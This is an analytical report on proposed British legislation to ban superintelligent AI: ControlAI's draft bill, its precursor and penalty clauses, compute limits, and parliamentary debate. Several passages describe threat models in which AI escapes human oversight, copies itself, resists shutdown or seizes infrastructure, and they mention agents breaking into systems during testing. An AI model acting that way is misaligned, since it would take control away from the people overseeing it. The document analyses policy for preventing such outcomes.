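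Sobel and ControlAI have a better definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a different bill. It covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" excludes the air-defence software, but the "and" means a system would have to be capable of all three, and it is not clear how anyone would test for upending international stability. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar described their bill as a way to stop "machines humans cannot control", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. That wording has the same weakness as clause 3, because the clearest proof that people cannot control a machine comes after they have tried and failed.

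Clause 3 would probably not stop the London laboratory. Its model might be able to do serious damage, but nobody has evidence that it can.

### Precursors

The rest of the draft's definitions deal with this problem by moving the line back to things that officials can observe now. They cover three kinds of precursor, and the home secretary would fill in the details by regulation:

- **Resources (clause 4)** are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The home secretary must list compute and may add others.
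- **Skills (clause 5)** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. Four are compulsory: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. They count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants (clause 6)** are scientific or technical goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The compulsory one is automated AI research and development.

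Under the draft, suppliers would keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, developers would take precautions against improving the skills, and work on accelerants would be a crime.

Evaluators could apply the skills test to today's models, and AISI already measures hacking ability. But the test would also cover much useful work. A model that learns to find software flaws for engineers to fix also learns much of what an attacker needs. ControlAI's draft requires precautions against neighbouring abilities that carry over into the listed skills, which would probably include ordinary programming. The draft counts an improvement as "material" if an expert would call it a meaningful increase. At the pace AISI has measured in cybersecurity, nearly every new frontier model would show a material improvement.

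AI research comes under the accelerants rather than the four skills, and this creates the London laboratory's first problem. Clause 6 concerns the kind of work the model does, so its good behaviour does not help. The same clause could affect the leading companies, which already use AI for much of their research.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how far its model Claude has taken over the company's research and development. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI shared each kind of work. A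 separate Claude evaluator then graded the work on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent and worked fully autonomously on none. Anthropic's own model did the grading, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but a rise this large is unlikely to be all grading error.

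OpenAI measures its progress differently. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Two months later, Udinmwen reported that the agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves.

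### What "material autonomy" leaves out

None of this would be illegal just because an AI did it, since Clause 6 covers only AI systems that act with "material autonomy". A system does so if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and these were not "specified or approved by a natural person in advance of each material stage".

The first condition excludes very little, because influence over methods is enough to meet it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software of all kinds. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it, so Claude was influencing the methods.

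Whether the work is lawful therefore depends almost entirely on prior approval. An AI may code an experiment to a researcher's design, or design the experiment itself if the researcher approves the plan before each stage begins. The work becomes a crime if the AI chooses a design or method and goes ahead without approval.

On this test, some of the work that Claude leads at Anthropic would probably be illegal in Britain. A high-level instruction may set the objective but leave the design open, and supervising work under way is different from approving it beforehand. How much would be illegal depends on the meaning of "material stage", which the draft does not define. If a whole project is one stage, a manager could approve everything at the start, but if each experiment is a stage, people would have to approve a huge number of choices that agents now make alone. Anthropic's safety monitoring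 gives some idea of the scale. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and human reviewers see about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its system flags each week.

Clause 6 also has a loophole. Under clause 5, on skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but clause 6 has no such wording. A researcher who approved forty plans in a morning with little thought would keep the London laboratory within the law. This is becoming more tempting, because approvers will have less reason to overrule an AI as its judgement improves. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and its score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own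 code*. Copying the words from clause 5 into clause 6 would help, although a court would still have to decide how much thought an approval needs.

Clause 6 does have one large advantage. It defines an accelerant as an *objective*, so it can cover a company before the company has succeeded. A ban on superintelligence needs this kind of early test. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Unless that supervision includes approval before each stage, this aim comes very close to what clause 6 describes.

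The bill would also stop some work that might make AI safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano similarly hopes that AI will help to solve the control problem. Clause 6 makes no exception for this work, and under clause 7 good intentions are no defence. People who think automated safety research is the best chance of controlling superintelligence will see this as a serious flaw. Others expect companies to use such research to convince themselves to build superintelligence, and will see stopping it as the purpose of the bill.

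Legislators could instead ban research from speeding up beyond some limit, since speed is what makes recursive self-improvement frightening, but nobody can measure research speed well enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much more productive its staff would have to be for overall progress to double. Redwood takes the estimate to imply that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times would be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An inspector could much more easily check whether someone had approved the plan for an experiment before it began.

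### Training compute

A limit on training compute would be the easiest to apply in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's 2024 AI Act set the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall just below it. The developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and the data centre's owner can check it against the number of chips in use and how long they run.

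ControlAI's draft does not make any training run illegal because of its size alone. Clause 4 treats compute as something to monitor, whereas at least one draft international agreement sets numerical caps on it.

The weakness of a compute cap is that a model's ability depends on more than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. The timing does not show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more spending. But whenever methods improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models than intended. Lowering the cap would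 compensate but would also catch more harmless models.

Companies can also move their chips to other work. In August OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models. Over the next week, the computing capacity given to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but more work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A cap on large training runs might similarly lead a laboratory to do many small ones instead.

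The London laboratory could continue if training its model took less compute than the cap, and that model might well be researching how to train a better successor with even less. Compute is more useful for deciding whom to inspect than what to ban.

### Beneficial uses and the word "research"

DeepMind's levels would best fulfil Hunt's promise to spare beneficial applications because they exempt narrow systems like AlphaFold, but testers could not apply them in time. A compute cap would apply regardless of a model's purpose. The bill's list of skills would hinder cyber defence, and perhaps drug design, where making a medicine requires some of the same knowledge as making a poison.

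The ban on automated AI research fits best with Hunt's claim that Britain need not sacrifice growth. Hospitals can use AI to read scans, and companies can use it to look for new drugs, without automating the development of its successors. But they would wait longer for better models. Hunt's claim is therefore reasonable for today's applications but much less certain for those that faster research would have brought.

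The word "research" in his headline would undo much of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the research behind a frontier model from the engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training. Read literally, a moratorium on research would stop the theorists but let the engineers keep building. A theorist's paper has no level of ability and uses hardly any compute, so only the precursor test, of the four approaches, could apply to it, through clause 6's reference to a "scientific objective". ControlAI's draft already goes some way towards restricting research, because under clause 7 it is no defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", though the prosecution would still have to prove intent or recklessness.

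A ban on all superintelligence research would also cover research on how to control it. Scientists could hardly reach the consensus on safety that the Superintelligence Statement requires if the law forbade them to study it. A ban on "development", the other word Hunt uses, would avoid this problem.

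## Writing the ban into British law

Within seven months of Hunt's article, the campaign group ControlAI published a full draft of a British law for the kind of ban he had urged. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) dates the publication to 7 September 2026. The next day Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the draft in the House of Commons as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the text and calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement".

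In his speech, quoted by Out-Law, Sobel told MPs that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. Sobel appealed to sovereignty, whereas Hunt had appealed mainly to the interests that countries share. Sobel borrowed the slogan of the 2016 Brexit campaign when he said "we need to take back control".

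Parliament does not appear to have published the bill's text. This is common at this stage because, as Parallel Parliament explains, an MP has to supply only a title and a short summary. ControlAI's draft is therefore the best guide to what the bill would do. Out-Law quotes a definition from the introduced bill that has "capability" where an earlier copy of the draft has "capabilities", and Parliament's calendar omits "Security" from the title, but neither difference affects the meaning.

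Hunt asked for a moratorium, but the draft sets no expiry date for the ban and no conditions for lifting it. The ban would last until Parliament repealed it.

### The offences

Clause 7 creates the two main offences. The first is intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or help develop one. The second is acting without that aim but with "reckless disregard" of the risk that one's work will have that result. Clause 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligence, and clause 14 makes it an offence to work intentionally on an accelerant such as automated AI research.

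The word "intentionally" protects developers less than it seems to. Under clause 14, the prosecution would have to show only that the London laboratory meant to automate its research, not that anyone there wanted a superintelligence. Clause 7 treats any activity designed to materially improve one of the four precursor skills as helping to develop superintelligence. A security company might deliberately train a model to break into networks by itself so that customers could fix the security flaws. It could be guilty of the same offence as a company trying to build a superintelligence, and its safety policy would be no defence.

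Recklessness is usually harder to prove, so the draft helps prosecutors in two ways. Suppose a company trains a better programming assistant and finds that the model has also become much better at hacking. The prosecution would normally have to prove that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, but clause 8 presumes that risk from the improvement in hacking. The prosecution must then show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. If the company has also broken one of the home secretary's rules on precautions, and the breach is connected with the risk, the breach is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

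This last presumption is fairly mild because the company can rebut it with evidence. The presumption of risk is more troubling because the draft sets out no way for a defendant to rebut it, and it could apply to nearly every new frontier model. Judges might read a right of rebuttal into the clause to protect the presumption of innocence, as British courts have done with other statutes, but a company could not be sure they would.

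Clause 22 extends liability to individuals. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence is treated as having committed it, and that could include an engineer who keeps the chips running. As a defence, the engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what the project was for and stayed in the job would probably have no defence.

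The ban also binds the Crown, so a Ministry of Defence laboratory would have to obey it. But the part of the draft that contains the penalties and inspection powers has no clause binding the Crown, and an Act binds the Crown only if it says so or clearly implies it. Inspectors might therefore have no clear right to enter a government laboratory that broke the law.

### The penalties

Anyone who built, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life, which is also the maximum under Britain's laws on chemical and biological weapons. Clause 18 sets the same maximum for automated AI research, which includes letting a model run experiments without prior approval. The court would have to consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation, so a junior researcher would be unlikely to receive a sentence close to the maximum.

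The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The 10 per cent limit applies once turnover exceeds £180 million, so a company with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined up to £200 million. For a company with a turnover of £50 million, the maximum would be £18 million, more than a third of its turnover.

If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For the larger company the calculation is:

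*£2 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ £274,000 a day*

Over a full year that comes to £100 million. The smaller company would pay up to about £6,850 a day.

Turnover is a poor measure of what some AI companies can afford. A start-up with billions of pounds from investors and no sales would face a fine of at most £18 million, and 5 per cent of its daily turnover would be zero.

Forfeiture would probably deter such a company more than the fine, because the company would lose what it had broken the law to get. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the relevant model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data, code, research records and hardware, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them. But the draft makes no exception for hardware that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider that had rented out its chips in good faith. The American bill is harsher on companies.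 The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Senator Sanders lists "the corporate death penalty" among the bill's sanctions.

The penalties for lesser offences create an incentive to destroy evidence. Obstructing an inspector, destroying records or ignoring an order to stop work carries at most two years in prison, a fine or both. A director who knew an inspection would uncover a superintelligence project would risk much less by destroying the records than by handing them over.

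### Compute suppliers and precautions

To find out who might be building a superintelligence, the government would start with the suppliers of computing power. Under clause 12 the home secretary would designate suppliers, beginning with those that provide a large share of the national total, and publish a list of them. Each would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power they used and, as far as it knew, what for. It would also regularly report to the home secretary its total capacity and the share that went to its largest customers.

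Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of an offence. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, but they can see where the money goes. A cloud provider may know only how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. The returns would help officials spot an unusually large project, but officials would often have to ask the customer what it was.

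Clause 13 would require developers to filter material likely to improve the precursor skills out of their training data, and to make sure that training did not reward those skills. Before setting the detailed rules, the home secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment of which dangers the rules addressed and how each precaution would help, with evidence that the precautions together were adequate and no more restrictive than necessary. The home secretary would have to review this assessment at least every six months.

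The draft forbids the home secretary to make rules on precautions without evidence or reasoning that they give "a reasonable degree of assurance". This is a good safeguard against both empty and excessive rules, but it could also prevent the government from making any. AISI's directors warned about the lack of reliable evidence for safety techniques in general, and a home secretary could run into the same problem with these precautions. Without the rules, prosecutors would also lose one of their two shortcuts to proving recklessness.

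### Inspections, orders and whistleblowers

A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security institute in London, argued for a statute partly because AISI's testing is voluntary. Clause 25 would make it compulsory. An inspector could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations and require the company to hand over an AI system for testing. The draft does not require a warrant, but it excludes private homes. The inspector could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. Clause 31 would let the home secretary delegate this work to a public authority, and AISI is the obvious candidate. Similar powers would be useful even to a government that thought a ban unnecessary, and Parliament could give them to AISI without one.

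The home secretary could also stop work before a trial. A suspension notice could order a person to stop an activity or to stop using particular equipment. It would require a reasonable belief that the person had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction would not require any breach of the law. The home secretary could issue one when a model's precursor skills had reached, or were approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security.

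An emergency direction lasts six months at most, and the home secretary can renew it only after a review and a statement to Parliament. A suspension notice has no maximum length and needs no statement, so the emergency power is more tightly controlled. The draft provides no special right of appeal against either. A company could ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully, but judges are usually reluctant to question ministers' judgment on national security.

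Inspectors would often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Clause 24 would require the government to set up secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, make retaliation a crime and give immunity to people who reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Under clause 23, companies that reported accidents could expect leniency if they had taken the required measures.

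The whistleblower immunity has a serious drafting error. It covers prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause would protect an engineer from a charge of obstructing an inspector but not from a charge of building the superintelligence they had reported.

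The timing is also wrong. The Act would come into force three months after it received royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, but the government would have six months to create the schemes for whistleblowers and companies. For up to three months, people could face life imprisonment for the main offences without the protection meant to encourage them to come forward.

### Missing rules and wrong numbers

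The draft leaves a lot to regulations, which are detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The home secretary must list the precursors in regulations, but the draft sets no deadline, and clause 14 would not prohibit anything until the regulations existed. A government that disliked the Act could weaken it considerably by delaying the regulations, and campaigners would have to go to court to speed them up.

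Most of the regulations would take effect unless either House voted against them, which almost never happens. Adding a new skill or accelerant would require the approval of both Houses. Ministers need some freedom because a list fixed in 2026 might miss what matters in 2028. But that freedom would also let them decide, with little scrutiny, much of what could be punished with life imprisonment.

Several cross-references in the draft are wrong. Clause 20 sets the penalty for ignoring the rules on precautions, but it cites clause 13(7), which is about the home secretary's own reviews, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. Read literally, the draft sets no penalty for that offence. Clause 34 refers to clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but the definition is in clause 35. Clauses 6, 18 and 25 contain similar slips. A competent drafter could correct all of these quickly.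 The errors matter mainly because judges are reluctant to repair a statute's wording to convict someone.

### Work abroad and the duty to seek a treaty

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts if "a substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. The London laboratory would still be covered if it rented chips in Texas while its researchers continued to design the experiments in London. If an American parent company directed the work, clause 38 would treat the parent as acting in Britain too, so the parent's turnover could determine the fine.

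But the laboratory could move its researchers to California along with the computing. Work carried out wholly abroad is not an offence, and most frontier AI companies are already abroad. Google DeepMind is the main exception. If it moved its most advanced research to the United States, Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue without reducing the danger.

The draft would make the government seek a worldwide ban. Clause 32 would require the home secretary to try to secure an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence, restricts its precursors and provides for inspection. The agreement should also let its members take measures to induce other countries to join. Clause 33 would require the home secretary to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least once every six months. The draft requires talks with the Five Eyes states (Britain's intelligence partners the United States,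 Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but it lets the home secretary decide which others to approach and does not mention China.

The home secretary would also report to Parliament every year on these efforts and include Britain's negotiating aims in the first report. Emergency plans for a superintelligence built in Britain or abroad would have to be ready within six months of royal assent, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months.

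This is the part of the draft closest to what Hunt asked for, and the part that least needs an Act. British governments can negotiate treaties without Parliament's permission, so ministers could start immediately. A statutory duty would make it harder for a later government to drop the subject quietly, and the annual report would help MPs hold ministers to account. But a court could check only whether the meetings had taken place and the reports had appeared. It could hardly order a minister to negotiate well. Sobel wants AI safety and regulation to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

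### The kill switch amendment

Before he introduced the bill, Sobel worked with ControlAI on a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down, as a last resort, during an AI emergency. ControlAI says that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. Sobel told The Telegraph that the harm from superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike".

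The amendment would fill a gap in the later bill. The home secretary can give an emergency direction only to whoever develops or operates the dangerous system, and that direction would be of little use if the company had lost control of it or refused to cooperate. The kill switch would let a minister give an order directly to the data centre running the system. The data centre's other customers, which might include hospitals or banks, would lose service too, which is a good reason to keep the switch as a last resort. It would not reach copies of the system on servers abroad. If Sobel is right that a superintelligence could copy itself and resist being shut down, an order to British data centres might come too late.

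It is unclear whether either House voted on the amendment. ControlAI describes it as a proposal and reports no result in the Commons or the Lords. Amendments from backbench MPs rarely pass without the government's support. If this one failed in the Commons, a peer would have had to propose it again in the Lords.

### Progress in the Commons

Sobel introduced the bill under the ten-minute rule, which lets an MP who is not a minister speak for up to ten minutes, at a busy time of day, in favour of a new law. One opponent may reply for the same length, and the House then decides whether the bill may be introduced. Permission does not mean that MPs support the bill, which must still go through every stage in both Houses. Few such bills get far, because Parliament gives priority to private members' bills whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot. MLex notes that MPs often use bills without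 government backing to draw attention to an issue. Sobel had a similar aim, and wrote that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

The next stage is the second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's general principles. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November, twelfth of 28. Debate on these Fridays normally runs from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and the first one or two bills usually take up most of it. A clerk then reads out the titles of the rest, and any MP can stop a bill by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 16th May 2025* (2025) records that an objection delayed a bill on dog attacks until July, while a bill on remote court hearings passed its second reading because nobody objected.

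It is unclear what happened to Sobel's bill on 13 November. Eleven bills were ahead of it, so MPs almost certainly did not debate it. Government whips routinely object to bills that ministers oppose, so it probably went no further. It could come back on another Friday, but it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session. Parts of it have a better chance of becoming law in a government bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on national security.

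## Winning over the British government

Britain cannot lead talks on a moratorium unless its ministers want to hold them, and in January 2026 they did not. By the end of November the prime minister was planning an international agreement on AI and warning that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", but he still did not propose a halt.

### The question of 26 January

Hunt started with a modest request. In his oral question, which Westminster Brief republishes, he urged Baroness Lloyd to take the risks of superintelligence seriously and to open talks with other governments on safety controls. Lloyd agreed that working with other countries was critical and said Britain was already doing it. But she kept to the government's general policy, under which existing regulators deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use.

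Under that policy, the medicines regulator looks at AI in medical devices and the data protection regulator looks at AI that handles personal information. Each knows its field, and companies do not have to satisfy a new regulator. But none of them decides whether a company may train a more capable model. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises a law firm on AI regulation, told the Lords three days later that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. A simpler problem is that a superintelligence might do its damage inside the company that built it, before anyone put it to use.

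Clement-Jones had already reminded Lloyd that Labour once promised to regulate AI companies. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), written for the House of Commons Library, the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most capable models. The government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. Clement-Jones complained that eighteen months later it had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that ministers did not speculate about future legislation.

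Her policy is compatible with the manifesto. If regulators handle most AI at the point of use, there is still room for the special rules Labour had promised for the few most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had still not written those rules by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

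Labour's manifesto did not promise a moratorium. The party could have done everything it promised and still let companies work towards superintelligence under supervision. The government had not delivered what the manifesto promised when Hunt asked it to go further.

### The debate of 29 January

Ten peers spoke in Hunt's debate on a moratorium before Lloyd replied, and most had about four minutes each. They chose to take part, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in the Lords as a whole. But the record on Parallel Parliament contains nearly every argument ministers would hear over the rest of the year.

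Three peers clearly supported Hunt. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "frankly, our only hope". He said that even a 1 per cent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry, and that experts put this one much higher. He admitted that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but thought there was no choice. His argument gives a minister a reason to try, but no reason to expect success.

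The Bishop of Hereford drew on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He wanted an international moratorium until developers could build wisdom and love into machines, along with safe ways to shut the machines down. He doubted that an algorithm could capture these virtues, so the moratorium could be permanent.

Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, made the most practical proposal. She asked the government to formally acknowledge the risk of extinction as a national security priority, and to seek verifiable commitments from all the major AI-developing nations. She suggested starting with the Commonwealth, which would be a friendly audience for Britain but includes neither the United States nor China.

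Clement-Jones was sympathetic. He listed ControlAI's proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, and called the government's response inadequate. He then said it was clear what the government should do, but did not explicitly say that it should pursue a moratorium.

Baroness Neville-Jones objected mainly to the timing. While Donald Trump was president, she said, the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others who tried. She wanted Britain to do what it could alone, by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies that used AI to report on it and submit to audits. These rules would leave superintelligence legal but give ministers information they would need for a moratorium later.

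Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium could not be enforced, a view he said he had reached after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. He did not explain why it would be unenforceable. He preferred a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models to AISI, and an ethics commission, which Baroness Harding had suggested on 26 January. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, also said that moratoriums do not work. He wanted Britain to set its own limits and cooperate with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia, partly because he expected AI to speed up research into how proteins cause and prevent disease.

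The most forceful opponent was Lord Markham, a Conservative. He said that building nuclear weapons takes huge facilities that other countries can see, yet North Korea still got the weapons. He believed that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. He thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so he feared a moratorium that restrained the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

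Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but Markham was partly attacking a one-sided one, which nobody in the debate had proposed. An international moratorium would still become one-sided if a member cheated, though, and Hunt had not said how anyone would detect cheating. Markham's claim about resources is weaker, at least for now, because the leading companies train their models in enormous data centres that a terrorist group could hardly build in secret. His idea of a winner also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it, and Hunt fears that nobody can.

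Lord Stevenson opposed the moratorium. He asked Lloyd to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence, arguing that discovery is "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". He did want regulation, but doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could take it on when it was already struggling with online safety. That concern is fair, because passing a law would not be enough without a regulator able to enforce it.

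### Baroness Lloyd's reply

Lloyd did not use the word "moratorium" in her reply. She repeated the policy of regulating at the point of use, praised AISI, and called its cooperation with the companies "the best way to proceed". She said that the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation.

Lloyd finished with Britain's ambition to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI, and told the Lords, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. That seems right, since Hunt thinks the race makes AI dangerous and Lloyd told him that Britain would be safer if it did well in that race.

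Her argument has some merit, because a country with no AI industry has little influence over how others build the technology and would depend on foreign companies for the AI used in its hospitals and defences. But the argument is strongest for AI that people can control. A competitive British industry would not protect Britain from an uncontrollable system, whoever built it. Britain can also be good at AI without building superintelligence. Hunt could support nearly everything on Lloyd's list of investments, from data centres to digital skills, and still ask for his moratorium.

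On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was considerable debate, but that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the government took that date seriously, it had about four years to pass a law, set up a regulator and negotiate with other countries. Its refusal to discuss legislation is hard to reconcile with that timescale.

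### Lord Browne's case for a ban at home

Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, wrote RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in 2026 as he retired from the Lords. In it, he compared superintelligence with nuclear war, which he had long considered the greatest threat to humanity.

Hunt recalled that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Today's AI scientists, he wrote, have made no such calculation, and many warn that there is no way in sight to control a system more intelligent than people. He added that a nuclear weapon is a tool, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

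The story of the atomic test is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof. The physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to calculate the risk before taking it. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. But for the same reason, nobody can show that it would end in disaster, so Browne sounds too certain when he says that if superintelligence arrived tomorrow "we would have no means of controlling it".

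Hunt wanted Britain to lead international talks, but Browne wanted it to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states that would ban it everywhere. Parliament could start on Browne's plan without waiting for anyone else. However, his plan is more open to Markham's objection than Hunt's, because Britain would be bound while its rivals were free. Browne answers that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so others should be willing to follow. That may be true of states that believe the warnings, but those that doubt them would see only that Britain had stopped competing.

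### A new prime minister and the September letter

Ministers kept giving much the same answer for months. In May Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told the Commons that the government was relying on AISI, on private companies that check AI systems and on "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. In July a minister told the Lords that "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

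That month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. His government broke up the technology department, and peers immediately demanded to know how this would affect AI policy and its funding, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. But Burnham also gave Narayan a place at the cabinet table, where the government takes its main decisions, as minister for AI. Until then, Hunt had been dealing with a junior minister in the Lords.

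Narayan's first big test was a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. On 7 September he told Parliament that all the incidents had arisen in testing or development environments. This is a problem for a policy of regulating AI at the point of use, because the agents were not yet in ordinary use. He announced no law on frontier AI, but pointed to £115 million for biosecurity work and a team to respond to agent incidents, and to new guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre.

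Narayan reasonably argued that existing security measures and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, the companies mainly needed to follow good practice. But he accepted that if AI's abilities grew faster than the means of controlling it, there could be a significant risk to public safety and national security. Better passwords and firewalls would not remove that risk, and he did not say what measures would.

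The next day the government refused to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, saying it was not the "right approach", Figueiredo reported. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Burnham on 11 September, asking him to change his mind. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a security threat.

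The 70 parliamentarians who signed included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. However, former ministers can sign statements that serving ministers cannot, and the 70 made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

It is unclear whether Hunt signed the letter, as Stan does not name him. Hunt and Sobel are both listed as supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, an earlier and milder text. Hunt's proposal is closer to the letter's request for an international agreement than to its request for an immediate British ban.

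On the day of the letter, Goldsmith also submitted a written question about talks with other governments on the dangers of superintelligence. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September that AI brought "serious risks", that AISI was sharing information with its counterparts abroad, and that existing regulators dealt with most AI systems at the point of use. Apart from the warning about risks, his answer was in line with Lloyd's position in January.

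### A change of tone in the autumn

The government's language began to change. In a letter to the MP Liam Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Read literally, that includes a moratorium, but ministers also use such wording when they have not decided anything.

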